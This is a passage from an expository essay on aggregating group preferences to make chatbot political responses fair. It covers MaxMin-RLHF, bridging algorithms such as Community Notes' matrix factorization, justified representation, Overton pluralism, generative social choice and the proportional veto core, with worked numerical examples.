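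Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must serve a group worse as the group's preferences become more unusual and its share of the data shrinks. In their experiments, the model predicted both groups' choices fairly well when the groups were equal in size. When one group was ten times the size of the other, the model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds the same disadvantage for minorities in a controlled setting and traces it to the reward-learning stage.

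In a small test with film reviews, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters from two groups, and the method assigned all of them to the correct group after four rounds. On one of the three datasets, the minority preferred the resulting model's responses to the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% using a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one data. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the minority did better under MaxMin-RLHF on all three datasets.

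A review can easily be both positive and short. Pleasing opposed political sides at the same time is harder, so these results don't show how well the method would work on abortion or gun control. Groups of real people are also messier than GPT-4's imitations of them.

The method struggles when the least satisfied group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. Maximin gives a small group as much say as a large one, but the group's reward model learns only from its own members' choices, and a few choices make a poor guide. Their alternative learns from everyone which features of a response people care about, then learns how much weight each group puts on each feature. They compared the minority's average score under the two methods:

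| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, shared features | Maths answers, MaxMin | Maths answers, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped at every minority size on film reviews, but on maths MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%. Presumably a group with enough data of its own gains less from other people's data. A simpler remedy, for a developer who can choose the raters, is to recruit more people from the small group.

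Reward models also make the baseline problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model trained on comparisons predicts choices from the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. Each group's zero point is therefore arbitrary. Adding 10 to every conservative reward would fit the data just as well, but liberals would then nearly always look like the least satisfied group. A developer could set each group's average reward for the starting model to zero, but maximin would then protect the group that had gained least from training rather than the group that is least satisfied. Approval scores on a shared scale avoid the arbitrary zero, though one side may still rate more harshly.

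Later methods change how the training works. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses no separate reward models and focuses training on the group whose preferences the chatbot currently fits worst. The method can tell the chatbot which group a user belongs to, so different groups may get different responses, which suits personalisation better than finding one response that both sides accept. *MPO* (2025) argues that training several reward models takes too much computation and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

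A bigger concern for political neutrality is that these methods usually average over prompts before comparing groups. MaxMin-RLHF does this in training, and *APPA* (2026), which adjusts the groups' weights during training, does it when measuring the results. MEA instead compares the sides on each prompt. A chatbot that argued only the conservative case on half its prompts and only the liberal case on the other half would average about 0.61 with both sides, so it would look perfectly fair if scores were averaged first but badly biased under MEA.

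*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) measures fairness prompt by prompt. It compares training on the lowest, average or highest group reward with an adaptive weighting. The adaptive version did best overall, with a fairness index that often reached 0.99. The index for a prompt is $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. This index can be high even when the groups' rewards differ noticeably. GPT's default in PARETO, with 0.60 from conservatives and 0.72 from liberals, would also get 0.99, and the one-sided conservative text would get 0.96.

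## Bridging algorithms

Social media companies had to choose between divisive and broadly acceptable texts before chatbot developers did. A post that one side loves can collect more likes than a post that both sides find useful, so ranking posts by likes can reward partisanship. Bridging algorithms instead reward approval from people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the wider aim as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides". Facebook has used bridging to rank comments, and X uses it to decide which user-written fact-checks to show.

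Bridging isn't quite the same as neutrality. Revel and colleagues point out that on a page shared by Celtics and Knicks fans, the posts that bridge best might all be about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams. A platform can promote those posts instead of the fans' arguments, but a chatbot has to respond to the question it gets.

Some bridging algorithms compare approval across groups that the operator has already identified. Others infer each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without putting anyone in a group.

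### Combining the scores of known groups

With known groups, the operator combines the groups' approval scores $s_g$ into one number for each response. The simplest choice is the minimum, which is the maximin rule. Polis multiplies the scores together, and Remesh uses a soft minimum, which puts extra weight on the lowest score without ignoring the others. A standard soft minimum for $G$ groups is

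$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{-\kappa s_g}\right)$$

When $\kappa$ is close to zero, this is almost the ordinary average of the groups' scores. As $\kappa$ grows, it approaches the minimum.

Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of statement A, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of statement B. B scores higher on both the minimum of the two approval rates (0.30 to 0.10) and their product (0.105 to 0.08), although A has the higher average. But B is hardly common ground, since about two thirds of each party don't approve of it. One statement can therefore get a higher bridging score than another even when neither bridges the parties well.

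Polis estimates a group's approval rate for a statement as the number who agree plus one, divided by the number who voted plus two, then multiplies the groups' rates to score the statement. If all three voters in a group disagree, the group's rate is 0.20. Without the adjustment, the rate would be zero, which would make the statement's score zero and let any group of three veto it. Scores also shrink as groups are added. A statement with a rate of 0.70 in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so an operator can't compare scores between conversations with different numbers of groups.

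The product is less affected than the minimum by a side that rates everything harshly. If one group halved all its scores, every product would halve and the ranking would stay the same. In the earlier example, where one side marks everything down by 0.05, both maximin and MEA switched to the tilted response. The product would still rank the balanced one first, by 0.43 to 0.42.

But the product also lets a very high score from one group make up for a low score from another. Compare the balanced response with a lopsided one that scores 0.95 with side 1 and 0.50 with side 2:

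| Score | Lopsided (0.95, 0.50) | Balanced (0.68, 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two sides | 0.725 | 0.685 |
| Product | 0.475 | 0.469 |
| Soft minimum, $\kappa = 10$ | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The average and the product pick the lopsided response, while the other two scores pick the balanced one. The soft minimum would also pick the lopsided response if $\kappa$ were below about 1.6. On the PARETO averages, all four scores pick the balanced response, because no text in the survey scored near 0.95 with either side.

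### How Community Notes predicts ratings

Community Notes doesn't ask its contributors about their politics, so it has no group scores to combine. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm. Contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

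- $\mu$ is an overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. It is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- $i_n$ is the note intercept, which the algorithm uses as the note's score.
- $f_u$ is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and $f_n$, the note factor, measures how steeply approval of the note rises or falls along that scale.

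If a note's factor is 0.5, the last term adds 0.2 to the predicted rating of someone at position 0.4 and subtracts 0.2 for someone at −0.4. The model does not label either end of the scale as left or right. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that reversing the sign of every position and every note factor would not change any prediction.

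The algorithm finds all these numbers together by minimising the following sum over the observed ratings:

$$\sum_{(u,n)} \Big[(r_{un}-\hat{r}_{un})^2 + \lambda_i(\mu^2+i_u^2+i_n^2) + \lambda_f(f_u^2+f_n^2)\Big]$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The other terms penalize large values, a technique called regularization, which limits how far a few ratings can move the estimates. Wojcik and colleagues set $\lambda_i$ to 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ to 0.03, so a large intercept is penalized five times as heavily as an equally large factor. The best fit therefore attributes as much approval as possible to shared viewpoints. If people at only one end of the scale like a note, the note factor accounts for most of their approval and the intercept stays low.

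In the original version, a note counted as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further condition that the note factor must be smaller than 0.5 in absolute value.

The 0.40 threshold applies to the note intercept, which isn't an approval rate. If every rater gave every note 0.6, the equal penalties on the mean, the rater's leniency and the note intercept would split that rating among the three, making each about 0.19. A developer therefore couldn't apply the same threshold to PARETO's approval scores and would have to set a new one by checking which responses passed it.

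Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users who weren't contributors. Republicans rated the notes it chose about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about three points more helpful. Even so, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Differences between contributors and ordinary users may explain this gap, but a gap of that size is also consistent with what the intercept measures.

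### The note intercept as a point on a line

Suppose that the overall mean and every rater's leniency and position are already known, and ignore the penalties for now. Subtract the mean and the rater's leniency from each rating and call the result $y_{un}$. The algorithm then has to choose the $i_n$ and $f_n$ that minimise

$$\sum_{u}\,(y_{un} - i_n - f_u f_n)^2$$

This is the ordinary problem of fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Each rater is a point, with their position on the horizontal axis and their adjusted rating on the vertical axis. The note factor is the slope of the line, and the note intercept is its height at position zero. For $N$ raters, that height is

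$$i_n = \frac{\sum f_u^2 \sum y_{un} - \sum f_u \sum f_u\, y_{un}}{N\sum f_u^2 - \left(\sum f_u\right)^2}$$

Goyal and colleagues give an exact formula that includes the penalties, and it reduces to this one without them.

If everyone on side 1 is at position $-a$ and everyone on side 2 is at $+a$, the best-fitting line passes through both sides' average ratings, because a side's average is the single value that best fits its ratings and a straight line can pass through both averages exactly. Adding 1,000 more raters to side 1 doesn't move the line if that side's average stays the same. Zero is halfway between the sides, so the line's height there is the midpoint of their averages, $(s_1+s_2)/2$, minus whatever the algorithm subtracted for the mean and leniency.

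The intercept therefore ignores the sizes of the two sides, as maximin does, but the two methods can rank responses differently. The intercept favours the lopsided response, whose midpoint is 0.725 against 0.685 for the balanced one, while maximin favours the balanced one by 0.68 to 0.50. In this simple case the intercept ranks responses exactly as average approval does when each side has equal weight, so a side that marks everything down doesn't change the ranking.

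### Where the scale has its zero

The midpoint result requires zero to be halfway between the sides, but the ratings alone don't determine where zero is. Adding a constant $c$ to every rater's position and subtracting $c f_n$ from every note's intercept leaves the predictions unchanged. The location of zero therefore depends on the penalties.

By itself, the penalty on raters' positions would put zero at the average rater. If 80% of raters were on side 1, that side might be at −0.2 and side 2 at 0.8. The line for the lopsided response would then have a height of 0.86 at zero. This is the response's average over all raters ($0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.50$), so the larger side would regain its advantage.

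The heavier penalty on intercepts pulls zero away from the majority and back towards the halfway point. If zero were close to the majority, every note that appealed only to the majority would have a high intercept and every note that appealed only to the minority would have a very low one. The method penalizes large values in both directions. When there are plenty of partisan notes of both kinds, the intercept probably falls between an average over sides and an average over raters. A developer who wants the sides to count equally shouldn't assume that the method guarantees it.

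When all of a note's raters are on the same side of zero, lower ratings from the more extreme raters can raise the line's height at zero. Suppose some raters are at 0.1 and the rest at 0.4. The line has to extend beyond the data to reach zero, and its height there is 1.33 times the average rating from those at 0.1 minus 0.33 times the average from those at 0.4. If both averages are 0.6, the height is also 0.6. If the more extreme raters' average falls to 0.3, the height rises to 0.7. The penalties dampen this effect, but *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score in the full algorithm too.

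### How much slant the factor limit allows

The limit of 0.5 on the note factor is what might stop a lopsided text from passing. The factor is the slope of the line, so it equals the gap between the two sides' scores divided by the distance between their positions:

| Positions of the sides | Slope for the lopsided response | Slope for the balanced response | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
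| −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The limit excludes the lopsided response if the sides are at ±0.4 but not if they are at ±1, where even the largest possible gap is barely too big. Positions near ±0.4 are more realistic for X, because Selvam and colleagues report that most raters there fall between −0.5 and 0.5. Even at ±0.4, the response is only narrowly excluded, and with sides of equal size, the penalty on factors would reduce the slope from 0.56 to 0.47 and the response would pass.

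Doubling every rater's position and halving every note factor would also leave the predictions unchanged, so this scale depends on the penalties, as does the location of zero. A limit of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of approval.

The limit is also far too loose to test for neutrality. The one-sided texts in PARETO had gaps of 0.26 and 0.28, so both would pass with the sides at ±0.4. To keep the gap below 0.10, a developer would need a limit of 0.125 with the sides at ±0.4, or 0.05 with the sides at ±1. If the groups are known, limiting the gap itself would be simpler.

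### Applying the method to chatbot responses

Community Notes shows no note when raters don't agree enough, as Meta's *Community Notes* page explains. Selvam and colleagues found that only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 had earned "helpful" status, and Truong and colleagues put the share at about 6% for Meta's version. The rule can have a high threshold because rejecting a note just leaves a post without one.

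If no candidate response passes, the developer could send the best of those that failed or have the model decline to answer. Declining might be tolerable if it were rare, and PARETO suggests it could be, since every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides. But if the developer picks the response with the highest intercept and drops the other conditions, the result is close to choosing by average approval. The rule still needs some limit on the gap between the two sides if it is meant to choose neutral responses.

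Contributors to Community Notes also choose what they rate. Most ratings come from people who happened to see a post, and Wojcik and colleagues cite research suggesting that contributors prefer to rate content from the opposing side. A note's raters can therefore be an unusual mix or come from only one end of the scale. A chatbot developer can avoid this by assigning responses to raters at random, as Stray and colleagues did.

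Community Notes has many more ratings from each person than PARETO does. Goyal and colleagues analysed 45 million ratings by about 412,000 people from the six months before the 2024 presidential election, an average of about 109 each. The original Community Notes algorithm dropped anyone with fewer than ten ratings, so it would have dropped everyone in PARETO. But when there are two stated sides, a developer can calculate the midpoint without matrix factorization.

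X's system uses only one dimension for viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second reduced the typical error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. Goyal and colleagues note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress. But members of Congress are much more loyal to their parties than voters are, and a single dimension described PARETO's participants much less well.

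An algorithm that places raters on a single dimension can miss a disagreement that doesn't follow that dimension. In the earlier example about labor unions, union supporters in both parties gave response X 0.9 and union opponents in both parties gave it 0.4. If the dimension follows party, X has a slope of zero and a midpoint of 0.65, so it passes the factor limit and ranks above Y, which every bloc scored 0.6. The algorithm would treat union opponents' objections as random error.

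Discarding raters is also harder to justify. After a first round of scoring, the original Community Notes algorithm removed about half of the raters: those whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, and people who wrote poorly rated notes. Goyal and colleagues propose instead giving more weight to raters whose scores track a note's estimated quality after accounting for viewpoint. Their method needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, measured against each model's own later estimates.

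One defense of giving raters unequal weights is that rating notes is a way of pooling information, not a vote. This seems reasonable when the question is whether a note corrects a false claim. But someone who dislikes a response about abortion hasn't necessarily made an error, even if most people on both sides accept the response. If the purpose is to find out whether people consider a response fair, giving that person less weight removes some of the evidence.

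### Bridging and text written by models

Some organisations use bridging to choose source material for a language model. On Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding, participants write opinions and vote on one another's. The software selects opinions with high approval across groups, and a language model condenses them into a shorter list. Experts then review the list, and participants vote on it. Revel and Pénigaud note that this could represent participants better than quoting a few of them. The final vote matters because a condensed statement can lose the wording that made the original acceptable to both sides.

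In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used bridging to choose rules for a chatbot. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them through Polis, then multiplied the groups' approval rates to select the rules for a "constitution". Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on this constitution. Participants judged general principles, not responses to political questions, and people who agree that a chatbot should be impartial can still disagree about whether a particular response on abortion is impartial.

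Supernotes, a 2025 system, gives a language model the notes that people have proposed for a post and has it write many new versions that combine them. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicts how a varied set of raters would score each version, and the system keeps the one with the best predicted support. When people compared these notes with the best existing ones for 100 posts, they preferred the new notes about 75% of the time. The same procedure could choose between several chatbot responses to one prompt if the developer had enough ratings of political responses to train the predictor.

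X has since let AI systems submit notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the think tank R Street Institute (2026), evaluated seven months of the results. AI-written notes needed 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for human-written ones. This suggests that models can write text that passes a bridging test, although some of the difference could come from which posts the AI writers chose to annotate.

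*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using bridging to train the model that writes the notes. In this method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model predicts how different types of users would rate a note. The developer calculates the expected note intercept from those predictions and uses it as the reward. Human raters would still decide which notes appear.

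Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding novelty in style or framing, so that the model keeps trying alternatives. Blandness may be less of a problem for a chatbot's political responses than for notes. PARETO's balanced texts all follow much the same plan, and people who liked them often praised their clarity. Persuasive errors are more worrying, since raters can only penalise the ones they notice.

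Using the intercept as the reward can also train a model away from political neutrality. Moving from the balanced response to the lopsided one would raise the reward from 0.685 to 0.725, even though side 2's approval would fall from 0.69 to 0.50. Training would push the model towards any such trades it could find. A developer could prevent this by subtracting a multiple of the gap between the two sides' predicted scores from the reward. Any multiple above about 0.09 would give the balanced response the higher reward, and a multiple of one half would make the reward equal to the lower of the two sides' scores, which is the maximin rule.

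## Proportional representation and the proportional veto

A bridging algorithm scores each text separately, so a platform that highlights the three best-scoring comments may please the same few people three times and give everyone else nothing. Suppose three left-wing and three right-wing raters read five comments:

| Comment | Left-wing raters who approve | Right-wing raters who approve | Lower approval rate of the two sides |
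|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | Ana | Raj | 1/3 |
| D | Ben, Cleo | none | 0 |
| E | none | Sam, Tess | 0 |

If the bridging score is the lower approval rate, the top three comments are A, B and C. Ana and Raj like all three, and the other four people like none. Revel and colleagues use a similar case to show how bridging can favour moderate comments and leave people with stronger views unrepresented.

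Justified representation (JR), a requirement from the study of committee elections, rules this out. When $k$ items are chosen, if a group of at least $1/k$ of all the raters approve of the same item, at least one member of the group must approve of a chosen item. Here $k$ is 3, so two people are enough to form such a group. Ben and Cleo both approve of D, and Sam and Tess both approve of E, so the platform has to choose D, E and one of the other three.

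Checking this doesn't require going through every possible group. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, gives a version that needs only one count for each item left out. If $W$ is the chosen set, $A_i$ is the set of items that rater $i$ approves of, and there are $n$ raters, then JR requires

$$\big|\{\,i : c \in A_i \text{ and } A_i \cap W = \emptyset\,\}\big| < \frac{n}{k} \quad \text{for every } c \notin W$$

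In words, fewer than $n/k$ raters may approve of a rejected item while approving of nothing in the chosen set.

JR is a fairly weak requirement, because a group of 1,000 people counts as represented if one of them likes one chosen item. Extended JR requires that if at least $\ell/k$ of the raters all approve of the same $\ell$ items, at least one of those raters approves of at least $\ell$ chosen items. Balanced JR matches each chosen item to an equal share of the raters, and fails if $1/k$ of the raters all score some other item higher than any of them scores their matched item.

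Longer lists also require larger panels. Kehne proves that a random sample of raters whose size is proportional to about $k^4$ is enough to find a set that satisfies JR for the whole population, and that in some cases the size must grow at least as fast as $k^3$. Doubling the number of items could therefore require roughly 8 to 16 times as many raters, although fewer raters were needed in the real approval data Kehne examined than in the worst case.

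### When only one response is chosen

With $k = 1$, JR protects a group only if it includes every rater. If all the raters approve of some response, at least one of them must approve of the chosen one. On a divisive question, usually no response has everyone's approval, and then any response satisfies JR, even one that no rater approves of.

Stronger versions of JR hardly help. Extended JR is the same as JR when there is only one item. Balanced JR rules out a response only if some alternative's lowest score is higher than the chosen response's highest score.

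A developer who wants proportionality therefore has to choose something other than a single best text, such as a set of viewpoints to include in one response, several responses to show users, or a response drawn at random with suitable odds. Another approach still picks one response but lets each group block some candidates, with larger groups able to block more.

### What it costs to represent everyone

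Revel and colleagues studied a platform that selects the $k$ comments with the highest total score subject to JR, where the score might measure bridging, civility or popularity. They define the price of JR as the best total score without the requirement divided by the best total score with it. In the six-person example, requiring JR lowers the best total bridging score from 1 to 1/3, so the price is 3.

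That is the highest possible price for three comments. Revel and colleagues prove that the price can't exceed $k$ for any score that gives zero to comments nobody approves of. If the score depends only on a comment's text, the price has no upper limit, because the comments a group likes could all have scores close to zero.

The price of JR is much lower if people fall into a few groups and each group has a comment that all its members like. With $\gamma$ such groups, $\gamma$ comments are enough to satisfy JR, and the platform can fill the other $k - \gamma$ places with the highest-scoring comments. The price is then at most $k/(k-\gamma)$, which is 1.6 for eight comments and three groups.

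They tested this on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they chose eight comments by three different scores. The first was the number of people who approved, and the second was the lowest approval rate among left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants. The third came from Perspective, a Google tool that rated the text for qualities such as reasoning and respect.

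| Score | Questions on which the top eight satisfied JR | People who approved of none of the eight | The same, after requiring JR | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Selecting comments that bridge political groups left out almost as many people as selecting them by approval count. Requiring justified representation (JR) reduced the share of people left out from 15% to 4% and lowered the total bridging score by only about 6%. On every question, one or two comments were enough to satisfy JR, so at least six places remained for high-scoring comments.

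The price of 1.18 for Perspective is misleading. The true price was exactly 1, because Perspective's top eight comments already satisfied JR on every question. The higher figure comes from the shortcut that Revel and colleagues used, which first adds comments to satisfy JR and only then uses the score. A developer could avoid this loss in score by checking the top-scoring set first and changing it only if it fails JR.

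The percentages depend on Remesh's predictions of the votes that participants didn't cast. They also come from reranking old comments, so they don't show how people would behave on a site that used this method.

### Several viewpoints in one response

A chatbot can represent several groups in one response by describing what each of them thinks. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views people treat as acceptable in public debate. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Ordinary training may already encourage this. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that training a model to be helpful makes its responses longer, and that a single response often combines several answers the model would have given separately before this training.

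Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well eight models do this. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three questions from a list of 60. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's response represented their perspective. The researchers clustered people by their votes and treated each cluster as a viewpoint. A response counted as covering a viewpoint if its average rating from that cluster was at least 4.

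The models covered between 35% and 42% of viewpoints on average. Combining the best of all eight models' responses would have covered 69%. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which 66% of the participants held, and the other seven models covered none.

This score can give a lot of weight to very few people. About 60 people answered each question, and the method sometimes found more than 15 viewpoints among them. On a question about Russia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the eight viewpoints. Only 7% of participants held the four that Claude covered, or about one person per viewpoint, while 86% held the four that Llama covered. JR guarantees representation only to groups with at least $1/k$ of the raters, so most of these tiny clusters would have no guarantee.

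Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. This version distinguishes Claude's result from Llama's, but it can give one-sided responses high scores. Responses that represented only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

Stray and colleagues object that a coverage score always improves as a response includes more perspectives, even though adding one group's view may lower another group's approval and longer responses are harder to read. "Always" is too strong, since participants judged how well a response represented them and might rate a cluttered one lower. The objection about length seems right, because a 150-word response gives two sides about 75 words each, six sides 25 each, and 17 sides fewer than nine each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026)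 adds that a model can look more pluralistic just by producing more views, including ones without human support, so an evaluator should also check whether people hold those views.

Coverage may also conflict with perceived neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the slant ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected, using seven models and 15 questions common to both studies. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. But with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

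### Generating the set of statements

Choosing which viewpoints to include is easier if the developer doesn't have to pick from a fixed list. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, treat every possible statement as a candidate. People describe their opinions in their own words, and a language model both writes new statements and predicts how each person would rate them. To produce five statements for 100 people, the method works as follows:

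1. The model looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate highly. More exactly, it tries to make the 20th-highest predicted rating as high as possible.
2. The method assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets those people aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining people until it has five statements.

If the model's predictions and statements are as good as possible, the resulting statements satisfy balanced JR, even compared with statements nobody has written. The goal is five clear statements that may contradict one another. Fish and colleagues wanted each person to have one statement that captured their whole view, because spreading people's claims across several statements would favour vague, inoffensive statements.

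They tried the method on abortion policy with 100 Americans, then showed the five statements to a new sample of 100. They matched each statement to 20 people, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than well represented. That is a good result for such a divisive topic, though each person needed to like only one of the five statements.

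A set of statements can still give a misleading picture of public opinion. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, imagine nine people who share an opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length, one for each opinion, would satisfy JR but make opinion look evenly split. Their method works within a limit on total length, and their version of balanced JR would give the majority's opinion 90% of the space, which leaves the minority 15 words in a 150-word response.

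Whether that is better depends on the user's question. It makes sense if the user asks what Americans think about abortion. If the user asks whether abortion should be legal, 15 words may be too few to make the minority's argument, and the number of people who accept an argument doesn't determine how good it is. Revel and Pénigaud similarly think AI summaries of public opinion can help people understand one another, but warn against using them to make binding decisions.

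### Showing several responses, or drawing one at random

A chatbot could also show a list of responses. If users treat the list as unordered, the developer can apply JR to it directly. But order usually matters, and most standard methods for combining rankings favour the majority. Lederer (2025) notes in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* that if 51% of the weight supports one ranking and 49% supports its exact reverse, most of these methods return the first ranking.

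Lederer instead requires the final list to agree with each ranking on a proportional share of the pairs. Suppose 51% of raters rank the liberal text first, the balanced text second and the conservative text third, and the other 49% rank them in reverse. There are three pairs, so each side is entitled to agreement on at least one. The order balanced, liberal, conservative satisfies this, but so does liberal, conservative, balanced. Lederer's main method would put the liberal text first because it narrowly has the highest Borda count. A user who read only the first response would see a one-sided text, so a proportional list isn't much use unless people read several responses.

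Drawing one response at random instead represents different views over many conversations. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a target population would. If 60% of people favoured a policy, the model would argue for it 60% of the time.

On the PARETO averages, giving people randomly chosen one-sided texts, with odds proportional to each side's share of the population, works worse than giving everyone the balanced text. With an evenly split population, each side would give the one-sided texts an average of about 0.61, compared with 0.68 or 0.69 for the balanced text. If only 10% of people were conservative, most conservatives would see an argument against their own position, and their average approval would be about 0.50.

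Random selection looks better when people dislike compromise. On abortion, conservatives scored the balanced text about 0.20 below the conservative one. If they scored the liberal text the usual 0.27 below the conservative one, a coin toss between those two would average only about 0.135 below it. Conservatives might therefore prefer the coin toss, even though any one user could get a text that was unfair to their side.

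### Giving groups the power to block responses

The proportional veto core (PVC) applies proportionality to the choice of a single response, without mixing viewpoints or relying on chance. Hervé Moulin introduced it in 1981, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to choose AI-written statements. A group that makes up a share $t$ of the raters can block a response if its members all prefer to it every response in a set that makes up more than $1 - t$ of the total. The PVC consists of the responses that no group can block.

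With ten equally likely responses, a group of 30% needs to agree on more than 70% of them, which means at least eight. If its members have identical rankings, they prefer eight responses to the one they rank ninth and nine responses to the one they rank last, so they can block those two. They can't block the response they rank eighth, because they prefer only seven others to it. In general, among $m$ equally likely responses, a group of $x$ out of $n$ raters with identical rankings can block its last

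$$\left\lceil \frac{x}{n}\,m - 1 \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A group of exactly 10% can block none of the ten, and a slightly larger one can block its least favourite. All the raters together can block any response if they all prefer the same alternative. Whatever the rankings are, at least one response always survives.

The size of a group matters a great deal. Suppose the eight kinds of response in PARETO are equally likely, and every rater ranks them in the order of their side's average scores:

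| Liberal share of raters | MEA picks | Highest average approval | Responses in the PVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Balanced | Balanced | Claude's default, GPT's default |
| 80% | Balanced | GPT's default | GPT's default |
| 90% | Balanced | One-sided, liberal | One-sided, liberal |

When conservatives are 10% of the raters, MEA gives them as much influence as the other 90%. Average approval gives them a tenth of the weight, but takes into account how strongly they feel. Under the PVC, they can't block any response, because with eight responses a group needs more than 12.5% of the raters to block one. The other 90% can block seven of the eight, leaving only their favourite.

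At 51%, the PVC oddly excludes the balanced text. Liberals score four responses above it, which is enough for 51% of the raters to block it, although they put Claude's and Llama's defaults ahead by only 0.01. GPT's default would also be excluded if conservatives liked Grok's slightly more, since conservatives' rounded scores for the two are equal. Because the PVC uses only rankings, differences too small to measure can decide which responses remain. Real raters on the same side would also rank the responses differently from one another, which would make some of these groups too small to block anything.

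### The Habermas machine

Chooi and colleagues developed their proposal partly in response to the Habermas machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. The Habermas machine helps a group that disagrees about a political question to agree on a statement. Members write down their opinions, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The system does this four times, then the members themselves rank the four winners and the same voting rule picks the final statement. Tessler and colleagues found that groups moved towards a common position after using the system.

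The voting rule is the Schulze method, which always picks the statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. In the PARETO example with 51% liberals, that would be the one-sided liberal text. The PVC excludes that text because the conservative 49% can block their three least favourite responses, and the liberal text is the one they like least.

Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements. Chooi and colleagues reply that this was true only on average, and that a system for finding common ground should protect minorities in every discussion. They have a point, because the voting rule doesn't stop a narrow majority from getting its way. But a majority can only choose a hostile statement if the language model writes one, so the drafting stage may provide much of the protection.

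### When a model can write endless responses

A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could list, so Chooi and colleagues define the PVC using the probability of getting each one. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which responses are drawn, and let $\mu_{\mathcal{D}}(S)$ be the probability that a draw falls in the set $S$. A group $T$ can $\epsilon$-block response $y$ if its members all prefer every response in $S$ to $y$ and

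$$\mu_{\mathcal{D}}(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

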